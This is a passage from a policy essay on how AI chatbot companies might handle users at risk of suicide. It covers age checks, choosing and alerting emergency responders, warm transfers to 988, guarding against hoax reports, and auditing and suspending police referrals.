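Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her father hits her and that she wants to die. An alert to him could put her in more danger. Before any alert, the chatbot should ask whether telling a parent would be unsafe, and a reviewer should read the answer. Some teenagers would say yes just to avoid trouble at home. If the company connected them with a counselor instead of alerting a parent, they would still get help, and the counselor could decide whether to involve a parent, another relative or child protection services.

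She can't name an aunt as her trusted contact, because OpenAI limits that feature to adult users. Letting teenagers choose a second adult would help those with unsafe parents. But an adult exploiting a teenager could try to become that contact, so a counselor should speak with the teenager before alerting anyone other than a parent.

Software that misjudges a user's age can apply the wrong set of rules. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who mention suicide, 100 are under 18, and the software classifies 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults correctly. It would treat 180 people as teenagers, half of them adults, and would treat another 10 teenagers as adults. OpenAI's practice of treating doubtful cases as teenagers would further increase the number of adults treated as teenagers.

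A 24-year-old who left home to escape her parents could be badly harmed if a company contacted them because its software guessed from her writing that she was a teenager. She is also unlikely to prove her age in the middle of a crisis. A guess about age justifies stricter limits on what a chatbot will discuss, but not a call to parents or the authorities. If no parent has linked an account, the chatbot should ask the user's age and offer a counselor. If a parent has linked one, the company already has better evidence of age than the software's guess.

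## Choosing the responder and handing over the case

Once the evidence justifies involving someone else, the company has to choose a responder, tell them where the user is and make sure they have taken over. Even a correct alert is useless if the ambulance goes to an old address or the crisis line doesn't pick up.

### The order of decisions

The chatbot should ask, "Have you taken anything or hurt yourself tonight?" before it offers a counselor. A user who has swallowed something to harm himself, or has a serious injury, needs an ambulance even if he feels well and wants to talk. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* similarly tells users who need treatment for an overdose or injury to call emergency services instead of a crisis line.

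If the answer is no, the company should pick the least forceful responder who can do what the user needs:

| Situation | First choice | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose, poisoning or serious injury | Ambulance | Firefighters or police as well, if the crew can't get in |
| Suicidal thoughts, willing to talk | Counselor | Another crisis line, with the chatbot staying until someone answers |
| Wants to hear from someone familiar | Trusted contact | Another person the user picks, then a counselor |
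| Needs a visit, agrees to one and has no weapon | Mobile crisis team | A friend who can come over or drive the user to a hospital |
| About to act, with the means at hand, after gentler steps have failed | Police, with a mental-health worker if possible | The ambulance service, if police decline to go |

When an option fails for reasons unrelated to the user, its replacement should be just as gentle. A busy crisis line is a reason to try another line, but it doesn't show that the user is in more danger. A trusted contact is an option only if the user has already set one up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that setting one up may be hard for someone in crisis.

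Calling 911 is a poor way to get a counselor for someone else. According to Police1, hundreds of emergency centers use a set of questions to help dispatchers decide whether to send responders or transfer the caller to 988. A transfer works when the caller is the person in crisis. If a company reviewer made the call, a transfer would connect the reviewer to 988 and leave the user alone in the chat.

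### Finding the user

Wireless carriers now send 988 a caller's general area so that the call can reach a nearby center. The FCC's *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2024), a rule from the federal communications regulator, withholds the precise location to protect privacy. A chatbot company may know even less. It has an internet (IP) address, account details such as a phone number or billing address, and whatever the user has typed. The billing address may belong to a parent, and the IP address may point to the wrong city.

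The quickest way to get a user's location is to ask for it. A user who wants help can type an address or tap a button that shares the phone's location. According to *Improving 911's Ability to Find Wireless Callers* (2019), 911 centers already have guidance on using location data from mobile apps. *Dispatchable Location Requirements* (2020) lists the services covered by a federal law on sending usable locations to 911. The list includes phone systems, internet calling and mobile text, but not chatbots.

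If the user won't say where he is, a 911 center can try to find out. A standard for crisis lines from NENA (2022), the association of American 911 professionals, describes a process that a company could follow too:

1. The caller works out the likely city and phones the 911 center there.
2. The caller gives the center the person's phone number, or the IP address with the date and time of the conversation.
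3. If there is a phone number, the center asks the mobile carrier to locate the handset. It can also ask for the subscriber's name and search its own records of earlier calls.
4. If there is only an IP address, the center asks the internet provider which customer was using it. The provider may require a form but no subpoena, and it usually answers immediately.
5. If the person turns out to be somewhere else, the center helps pass the case to the right one.

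Internet providers give these details to 911 centers but not to crisis lines. Chat-based crisis centers told NENA that they located the person about 90% of the time once a 911 center agreed to contact the provider. This self-reported rate leaves out cases in which the 911 center wouldn't try. The search can also fail if the person uses a VPN, which hides the real IP address, or shares a connection with an apartment building or library.

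A reviewer in San Francisco who dials 911 reaches San Francisco's emergency center, even if the user is in Ohio, so the company needs an up-to-date list of direct numbers for local centers. Dialing a short number such as 999 or 112 from an American office also won't reach responders in London or Madrid. For cases abroad, the company also needs someone who speaks the local language. Going through the FBI, as OpenAI did in the Brazilian case, would take too long after an overdose.

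A better arrangement would be to sign agreements in advance with a crisis line in each country. Its staff could join the chat, with the user's consent, and call local responders if necessary. Without such an agreement, the chatbot can help most by showing the correct local emergency number and urging the user, or anyone nearby, to call it.

### Connecting the user to a counselor

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently don't refer users to resources. When they do, they usually show a helpline number. ChatGPT gets its local helplines from ThroughLine, a company that sells platforms the tools to direct users to support, and users can open a helpline in one click. OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with the helpline or monitor what happens next. This protects users' privacy,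 but they have to start again with a stranger, and OpenAI can't tell whether anyone answered.

Many people who see a helpline don't use it. Around 3,800 people a month complete a test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score high but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

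*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested a program that encouraged people to use crisis services. In the follow-up survey, nobody reported using them, although a separate daily survey recorded three uses of some kind of help, including one call to a crisis line. In 46% of 165 responses, people said they hadn't thought the services would help, and in 42% they said they had handled the problem alone. Only 20% cited time and effort. A warm transfer removes much of the effort, but it doesn't address the more common belief that the services won't help.

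People follow a human counselor's referral more often. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers to 988's predecessor whom counselors had referred to health care. Of these callers, 41.9% followed through. The rate was 76.7% among those already in treatment and 26.1% among the rest. These referrals were for later care, so the results don't show how many chatbot users would accept a counselor on the spot. No trial seems to have compared displaying a phone number with a warm transfer from a chatbot.

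In a good warm transfer, the chatbot would ask permission, write a short summary that the user could edit, and keep talking until the counselor replied. In a standard for cooperation between 911 and 988, NENA (2025) recommends warm transfers for both services and strongly advises against transferring someone before reaching the person who will take over.

Even these services can't always transfer a conversation. NENA and NASNA's *988 launch memo*, written for 911 centers, said that 988 counselors had to relay the facts to 911 because they couldn't transfer calls directly. The 2025 standard does allow call transfers. If a text or chat can't be transferred and the risk is imminent, 988 staff must contact the 911 center themselves. A chatbot company would also need a technical link and an agreement with the crisis line to transfer a conversation.

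It would also need to know how long the wait was. GAO found that 988 answered calls in an average of 31 to 39 seconds, depending on the month. Monthly averages ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, and from 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes for chats. Calls that local centers don't answer within about two minutes go to national backup centers, as do texts and chats after about five minutes. The backup centers work only in English, so people who choose the Spanish service may have to wait longer.

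People who confide in a chatbot will probably want to keep typing, so they would be transferred to 988's text and chat services, which are slower than its phone line. Those services received 212,683 texts and chats in September 2025, or about 50,000 a week. If 1% of the ChatGPT users estimated to show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week accepted a transfer, 988 would receive 13,500 more texts and chats a week, an increase of more than a quarter. Waits grew when texts and chats surged in June and July 2024, so a company should agree with 988 on how many transfers to send and how to fund them before it offers the feature. In the meantime, the chatbot could show the current wait for each service and suggest a voice call when the wait for texts is long.

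### Whether 988 and 911 accept reports from software

A company employee can call 988 or 911 about a user, but 988 is slower after an overdose. Under NENA's 2025 standard, 988 should transfer to 911 anyone who reports another person's suicide attempt, so that the 911 center can question the caller directly. The company should therefore call the user's local 911 center directly.

The position of software that makes the call is less clear. NENA's glossary entry *Call* includes "non-interactive" emergency calls, which start automatically, carry data and typically have no human at the sending end. 911 centers therefore already have a category for automatic reports. The federal rule *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, published on eCFR, prohibits using an automatic dialer or an artificial voice to call a 911 line, except for emergency purposes. The FCC confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices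 count as artificial. The underlying statute, published on govinfo, also covers callers outside the US who phone someone in the country.

A genuine call about an overdose should fit the exception. But the rule doesn't oblige a 911 center to act on it, and each center sets its own procedures. NENA's standards for crisis lines also assume that a trained person has assessed the danger before anyone phones 911, unless the person at risk has already begun an attempt. A dispatcher can't find out from a recorded message whether the user is still awake. A company that wants its software to place calls should first test the arrangement with local centers and have a person ready to join the call.

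### What the alert should contain

NENA's 2025 standard lists what a 988 center should tell 911, and most of the list suits a chatbot company. The alert should give:

- the company's name, the reviewer's name and a callback number that a person will answer
- the user's name, phone number and address, as far as the company knows them
- what the user said he had done or was about to do, and when he said it
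- whether he is still replying, and whether he agrees to the visit
- any known weapon or other danger to responders
- what the company doesn't know
- which responders it is asking for

Crisis lines also have to tell 911 where identifying information came from. This matters even more for a chatbot company, because an address the person typed two minutes ago is much better evidence of where he is than a billing address from March. It is useful for a dispatcher to know that the person said he has no gun, but the company can't promise that there is no gun. If nobody asked him about weapons, the company should say so in the alert.

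For the user at two in the morning, the reviewer might say:

"At 2:00 a user wrote that he had just swallowed a bottle of acetaminophen. He gave us this address, and it matches his billing record, but we can't confirm that he's there. He is awake and talking to our counselor. He has refused an ambulance. He says he has no gun, and he hasn't threatened anyone. Please send an ambulance, without police unless the crew needs them."

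The alert should leave out the transcript, guesses about diagnosis, and anything about the user's sexuality, immigration status or past drug use that responders don't need. It should also leave out the software's risk score. A dispatcher who hears "99% risk" may think the user is almost certain to die, even though most alerts with that score could be false.

### Why an ambulance request may bring police

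The caller can ask for an ambulance, but the dispatcher decides who goes. NENA advises each 911 center to set written rules for when to send an ambulance alone, a co-responder team or another alternative instead of the usual police response. Where a center has no such rule, police may go by default. The Vermont Department of Mental Health's *988 Emergency Response to Imminent Risk* tells residents that a counselor who finds a risk of death may involve police or, if one is available, a mobile crisis team.

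Police also come for practical reasons. An officer on patrol may be closer than the nearest ambulance. Ambulance crews often wait nearby until police tell them a scene is safe, and they may be unable to take someone who refuses to go. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* reports that SAMHSA planned to have states count the 988 contacts that led to police being sent, which may provide better figures on how often police come.

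The reviewer should ask the dispatcher whether police will go. If they will, the reviewer can ask for an officer with crisis training and suggest that officers stay out of sight unless the ambulance crew calls them. The counselor should then tell the user that police are coming, since the user may have agreed to an ambulance believing they would not. In England, ambulance services have their own control rooms and many police forces try to avoid health calls, so an ambulance is more likely to come alone.

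### False reports

In December 2017 Tyler Barriss phoned city hall in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles. He falsely claimed to have shot his father and to be holding his family hostage, and gave someone else's address. Police went there and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the call. Barriss couldn't reach Wichita's emergency center by dialing 911 from California, so he used an ordinary number, as a chatbot company would have to. Dispatchers therefore have good reason to be suspicious of urgent calls from far away.

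A chatbot could make this crime easier. Someone could sign in to another person's account, pretend to be suicidal and let the company call the police. The report would be more believable than an anonymous call because it would come from a well-known company's trained staff.

The company can make several checks within a minute or two. It can see whether the account has just been used from a new device or another country, whether the address matches information it already had, and whether similar messages were sent to other accounts that night. It can also phone the number on the account, which may reach the real owner. None of these checks is conclusive, because a suicidal person may be traveling, using a VPN or borrowing a laptop.

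A suspicious report may still justify an ambulance. Suppose a strange sign-in lowers the chance of a real overdose from 50% to 8%. That is above the 5% threshold suggested earlier for an ambulance but below the 10% minimum for police. The reviewer should tell the dispatcher about the sign-in, so that any officers who do go know the person at the door may have no idea why they came.

Dispatchers also need a way to verify that a caller represents an AI company. Anyone can claim to work for OpenAI, and AI-generated voices make impersonation easier. Companies could give 911 centers a callback number so that dispatchers can check the caller's identity before sending anyone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, argues that training matters most in telling hoaxes from real emergencies, and that safeguards vary because many counties and cities run their own 911 systems. A company therefore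 can't assume that the center it calls will catch a hoax its own staff missed.

### An overdose, minute by minute

This example uses invented times and assumes a company with reviewers and counselors on duty all night. The user has just swallowed the pills.

| Time | In the chat | Outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | He writes that he has taken a bottle of acetaminophen. The chatbot asks where he is and urges him to call 911. | Software moves his message to the front of the review queue. |
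| 2:02 | He gives a street address but says he doesn't want an ambulance. | A reviewer reads the messages and brings in a counselor. |
| 2:04 | The counselor explains that the pills can destroy his liver even if he feels fine. He says he'll sleep it off, and that he has no gun. | The reviewer sees that the address matches his billing record and finds the number of the local 911 center. |
| 2:06 | The counselor tells him that an ambulance is coming and why. | The reviewer gives the alert. The dispatcher sends an ambulance and, under local rules, a police officer. |
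| 2:09 | The counselor mentions the officer. He gives his apartment number so that nobody wakes the neighbors. | The reviewer passes it on and asks that the officer wait downstairs. |
| 2:16 | He unlocks the door. The counselor stays until the crew is with him. | The dispatcher confirms that the crew has reached him and gives the reviewer an incident number. |

The counselor overrides his refusal because he doesn't seem to have understood the danger. The reviewer and the counselor work at the same time, so he is never left alone while someone makes a phone call. 988 centers also aim to have a supervisor or colleague call 911 while the counselor keeps talking.

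The case would be much harder if he had stopped replying at 2:01 without giving an address. The reviewer would have to decide without a counselor's advice, and the 911 center would have to get his location from a carrier or an internet provider. If the billing address were out of date, the first ambulance might go to the wrong home. With acetaminophen there would probably still be time to treat him, but with a faster-acting drug there might not be.

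If ChatGPT had shown him only the 988 number and he had texted it during the month with the slowest response times, he might have waited more than 12 minutes for a counselor, who would then have had to contact 911.

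## Auditing the escalation process

When the ambulance crew reaches the user at 2:16, the company learns that its alert got through, but not whether he had swallowed the pills, how the police officer treated him, or whether a hospital held him for a week. Unless someone finds out, the company can't know whether its procedure helps or hurts people, and it can't replace the guesses behind its thresholds with data.

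### Five questions for an auditor

| Question | Record to keep | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Were the alerts right? | What responders and the user later reported about the danger | Share of alerts that were correct, with unknown cases listed separately |
| Did the company miss dangerous cases? | Deaths, attempts and complaints involving users about whom it alerted nobody | Estimated share of real emergencies that led to an alert |
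| Who went? | The service the company asked for, the service that came, and both times | Share of ambulance requests that brought police; minutes from message to arrival |
| What happened to the person? | Force, injury, arrest, involuntary hold, bills, later attempts, death | Number of each per 100 dispatches |
| Did some groups fare worse? | Language, plus race and disability if the person chooses to give them | The same measures for each group, with margins of error |

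Each case needs to keep the same ID number from the first software flag to the last follow-up. The company should also keep the alerts that its reviewers dismissed, because some may be about people who needed help and didn't get it.

An auditor can't always tell whether an alert was correct. If a user claims to have taken an overdose, a hospital can usually confirm it. But if police go to prevent a suicide attempt and find the user alive and calm, they may have saved him, or he may never have been in danger. An auditor should count such cases as uncertain and report the share of correct alerts as a range. For example, if 30 of 100 dispatches met a confirmed emergency, 40 clearly didn't and 30 were uncertain, between 30% and 60% of the alerts were correct.

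The company can also check its predictions against what happened to users when it did not send help. Suppose reviewers gave 500 of these users each a 20% chance of attempting suicide within a day, and 10 of them did. The actual rate was 2%, so the reviewers' estimate was ten times too high, unless counselors in the chat talked many of the others out of it.

### What the published figures leave out

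Readers can't answer any of these questions from OpenAI's count of more than 200 police referrals in a quarter. Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, say how many led to arrests or charges, or compare the total with earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from. Even the total is ambiguous, because if OpenAI reported one user to both the FBI and a local police department, it could count that as one referral or two.

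OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other safety problems, and it will include anonymized examples and "relevant data". But Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country. The report may not cover suicide alerts.

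Examples a company picks itself may also leave out its worst failures. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's April 2026 account of its safety procedures didn't mention Tumbler Ridge, although Altman had apologized to the town days before.

OpenAI already publishes better figures on the data that governments request from it. According to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, in the second half of 2025 the company received 224 requests for information such as names and payment details, and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, affecting 307 accounts. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data for one. The company could publish a similar table for referrals it makes on its own initiative, showing how many users it reported, how many of them the police visited and how many were hurt.

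California's SB 243 will produce annual reports from July 2027, but they will contain very little. According to the final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a report may include only three things:

- the number of times the company referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about suicidal thoughts or actions

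A million referrals could mean a million users each saw a helpline once, or 10,000 users each saw it 100 times. A rise in referrals could mean more users were in distress, the software had improved, or the company had started showing the helpline to almost everyone. The reports won't include false alarms, missed cases, police visits or what happened to anyone, though a company could publish those figures elsewhere.

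An earlier draft of the bill, from July 2025, would have required companies to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025). Companies would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the final law contains neither the counts nor the audits.

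California has since brought audits back for products that children use. SB 1119, passed in September 2026, requires a child safety audit by January 2029 and an independent one every two years after that, according to the text on CalMatters (2026). From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Auditors will check whether companies have set up and followed such policies. The law doesn't require them to find out what happened to the children, so an audit could miss harm caused by a company that followed its policy perfectly. The law also exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032.

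Publishing more numbers won't help if nobody has defined them, as 988's records of dispatches and imminent-risk calls show. Drapeau also found two monthly reports that listed answered calls but no received calls. When a center sent two conflicting reports for the same month, he kept the one with the higher imminent-risk counts, a sensible way to avoid undercounting that could have inflated the totals. A company can prevent much of this by giving every case exactly one final outcome and rejecting impossible entries as staff make them.

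### What 200 referrals without an injury would show

Suppose a company makes 200 police referrals and learns that nobody was seriously injured. The true rate of serious injury could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, each referral has a 98.5% chance of causing no serious injury, so the chance of 200 in a row without one is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. When something hasn't happened in *n* cases, statisticians estimate the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence by dividing three by *n*.

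The shortcut works only for cases with known outcomes. If the company learned the outcomes of 60 of the 200 referrals, the upper limit would be 5% (3 ÷ 60). The other 140 people might also have fared worse than the 60, since someone in a hospital or jail is harder to reach.

Rare harms take far more cases to measure. To show that police use non-fatal force on fewer than 1 in 1,500 people, a company would need 4,500 visits without any force, which would take more than five years at 200 visits a quarter. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 visits end in a death, it would need 300,000 visits without a death, which would take 375 years. A company therefore cannot show from its own records alone that its referrals are as safe as the average crisis visit. Companies should use the same definitions so that researchers can combine their figures.

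More common outcomes are easier to measure. If 40 of 200 visits led to an involuntary hold, the true rate would probably be between 15% and 26%, which is precise enough to help set a threshold.

### Finding the cases nobody flagged

Missed emergencies are harder to count than false alarms because they produce no alert. If 1 in 100,000 unflagged conversations contains an emergency, an auditor who reads a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding none. To find ten, auditors would have to read around a million conversations. At three minutes per conversation, that would take about 25 people a year.

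The auditor can find many more missed emergencies by using the software's risk scores to choose which conversations to read. Suppose 10 million unflagged conversations include 100 emergencies, and half of those are in the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the cutoff. An auditor who read those 10,000 and recognized every emergency would find 50.

The other 50 would be scattered among nearly 10 million conversations that the software scored as safer. Ignoring them would overstate the company's detection rate. If the company had correctly flagged 300 emergencies, the auditor would calculate that it caught 300 of 350, or 86%, when it had caught 300 of 400, or 75%. A second detection model could check many of the low-scoring conversations, as in the study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, although both models may miss the same emergencies.

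Investigating deaths and complaints can reveal failures that no score would. The company should give relatives, crisis lines and hospitals a simple way to report that a user died or attempted suicide, and then check whether its software or staff had detected any sign of risk. SB 1119 will require such a public reporting channel for risks to children. A single report can reveal that the software misses a whole category of message, but reports can't show how often emergencies go unnoticed, because many families never learn that the person used a chatbot.

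In England and Wales, coroners hold public inquests into suspected suicides and can write to organizations they think should act to prevent further deaths. Those organizations have to reply. The United States has no comparable national system, so American companies will more often learn of a death from a journalist or a lawsuit.

### Testing the software and the reviewers

An auditor can write test conversations with known right answers and enter them through accounts that look ordinary. Some should describe an overdose, some a vague plan, and some a novelist's scene or a joke about work. The auditor then records whether the software flagged each one, what the reviewer decided and how long it took. From these records, the auditor can tell the software's mistakes from the reviewer's, which wasn't possible in the outside tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts.

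These tests must stop before a real dispatcher sends anyone. The company can route the final call to a colleague who plays the dispatcher, and test the real connection with a 911 center by appointment. The tests cover only the dangers that someone thought to write about, and reviewers may learn to recognize the tests.

Blind second review checks the reviewers' judgment on real cases. A second reviewer reads the same material without knowing what the first one decided or what happened to the user. Hiding the outcome matters because a message can look like an obvious warning once the reader knows its author died. The sample should include dismissed alerts as well as approved ones.

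Simple agreement rates can be misleading. If two reviewers each dismissed 95% of alerts at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so a reported agreement rate of 92% would be barely better than chance. The auditor should report how often the second reviewer agreed with the decisions to send help. A disagreement there means that someone may have faced a police visit because of which employee was on duty.

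Differences between reviewers could also help show whether dispatches save lives, which is the most important open question. If the company assigned cases to reviewers at random, researchers could compare later deaths and suicide attempts among users whose reviewers sent help readily with those among users whose reviewers seldom did. The Allegheny County study used differences between doctors in the same way. This comparison would require thousands of cases even if the benefit were large, which is another reason for companies to pool their records.

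### Following up and reviewing deaths and injuries

The company should ask the responding agency who went, when they arrived, whether they used force and where they took the person. An incident number makes the case easier to find, but many agencies keep poor records, as reporters found when they asked cities about the use of force after mental health calls. When a company first arranges to contact local 911 centers, it could ask them to agree to report outcomes. Hospitals generally can't tell a company about a patient without the patient's permission, so the company would have to learn about most holds from the people who were held.

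If the person agrees, a counselor or independent researcher should contact them after about a week and again after about three months. A few questions would cover most of what an auditor needs to know: whether the danger was real, whether anyone used force, whether a hospital held the person and what it cost, and whether they would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts again. The last answer would provide some of the missing evidence on whether intervention makes people hide such thoughts.

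Many people won't reply, and the results should account for them. If 35% respond, as in an early study of crisis-line callers, and 80% of those are glad that help came, the share of all people visited who were glad could be anywhere from 28% to 93%.

A company should separately review every death or serious injury, whether it followed a dispatch or happened to a user whom nobody flagged. It could start each review within 72 hours, the 988 network's target for reviewing involuntary dispatches. The reviewers should include a clinician, someone from the emergency services and someone who has been through an involuntary hold, none of whom worked on the case. The reviewers should establish what the staff knew at each point, which gentler steps the staff tried and what they told the dispatcher.

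SB 1119 will require a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has alerted a parent, or if it knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. The law has no similar rule for adults.

A company's lawyers may object that a frank review would help families sue. Many US states protect hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors from use in court, and legislators could extend similar protection to reviews of AI escalations. They should protect only the reviewers' opinions and keep the chat logs and call records available to families.

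### Comparing groups

A company usually knows what language a user writes in but not the user's race or whether they have a disability. It shouldn't guess from names or writing style, because the guesses would often be wrong and create sensitive records about people who never agreed to them. It can ask during follow-up and accept a refusal, though this will leave gaps. According to Drapeau, 163 crisis centers reporting data for April to September 2021 recorded the caller's age as unknown about half the time, even though age is a much easier question than race.

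Small sample sizes are the other obstacle. If 26 of the 200 people in the earlier example were Black and none suffered a serious injury, the true injury rate for Black users could still be as high as 11.5%. For the remaining 174, the limit would be 1.7%. The company could truthfully report that it had found no racial difference even if the true difference were very large.

Test conversations can partly solve this, because an auditor can collect as many as are needed for the comparison. Native speakers could write the same 500 emergencies in English, Spanish and Tagalog, and speakers of different English dialects could write their own versions. Deaf users and people who type with assistive software should write some too. If the software flags 90% of the emergencies in one version and 70% in another, the company has found a problem without waiting for someone to get hurt.

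Such tests can't measure what happens after responders arrive. The software could be equally accurate for Black and white users and still do more harm to Black users if police are more likely to use force against them. A deaf user may not hear an officer's order. The auditor should therefore compare injuries and holds as well as alerts, and check whether the company passed on what responders needed to know about a user's disability.

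### Whether auditing means more surveillance

A privacy advocate can fairly object that a company already reads too many conversations about suicide, and that an audit would let more strangers read them. Auditors would also read some conversations from people who did nothing to trigger an alert.

Only the search for missed emergencies requires opening conversations that no reviewer has seen. Test conversations contain no real person's private information, and checks on false alarms, response times and injuries use records the company created when it sent the alert. The company can limit the search to users who have agreed to it, as in the study of Ash, though people who agree may differ from those who don't. It can also remove names and places before anyone reads the text, and delete its copies when the audit ends.

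Outside auditors can review conversations without taking any away. SB 1119 lets companies restrict what auditors copy and require them to work on the premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar arrangement that began in November 2026, in which four research organizations evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure on-site environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI could extend this arrangement to its suicide alerts, using auditors with clinical training.

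Published tables can also identify people. "One police referral, Wyoming, deaf woman" might be enough for her neighbors to recognize her. The company should combine small groups before publishing and give the full figures only to the auditor. SB 1119 requires too little disclosure. It keeps audit reports confidential when the attorney general obtains them, and it requires companies to publish only a high-level summary, which could leave out the rates of injury and error that the public most needs.

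These precautions only reduce the intrusion, and some users will still object. But a company that can't justify letting an auditor read a few thousand conversations would find it much harder to justify sending police to people's homes based on what its own staff read.

### When to suspend police referral

A company that sends police to suicidal users should decide in advance what would make it stop. It should suspend these referrals if any of the following happens:

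- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury during a visit the company requested.
- Fewer than 10% of the last 100 visits met a real emergency, even if the auditor counts every uncertain case as one.
- The company can't find out what happened to more than a quarter of the people visited.
- No counselor or supervisor is available to make the decision.
- The software fails its test conversations after an update, or false reports suddenly increase.
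- One group suffers clearly more injuries or holds per visit than others, and the company can't explain why.

The 10% figure is the lower of the two police thresholds suggested earlier, and the company should revise it along with them. Stopping after one death makes sense early on, because if the risk were really 1 in 100,000 per visit, the chance of a death in the first 200 visits would be only 0.2%. A death that early would suggest that the company was sending police to unusually dangerous situations or telling them the wrong things. Even a careful procedure will eventually lead to a death, so one death after 50,000 visits would be much weaker evidence, and the company might pause referrals only in the area concerned while it investigated.

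A suspension could also lead to a death, so it should be as narrow as possible. The system should still connect people with counselors and trusted contacts, and call ambulances for suicide attempts already under way. Referrals about threats to other people need separate rules, because suspending those referrals would put possible victims at risk.

Someone outside the team that runs the alerts should have the power to suspend them and to lift the suspension. If the cause was a faulty update, passing the tests again might be enough to lift it. If someone died, the company should publish what the review found and what it has changed before the alerts resume.
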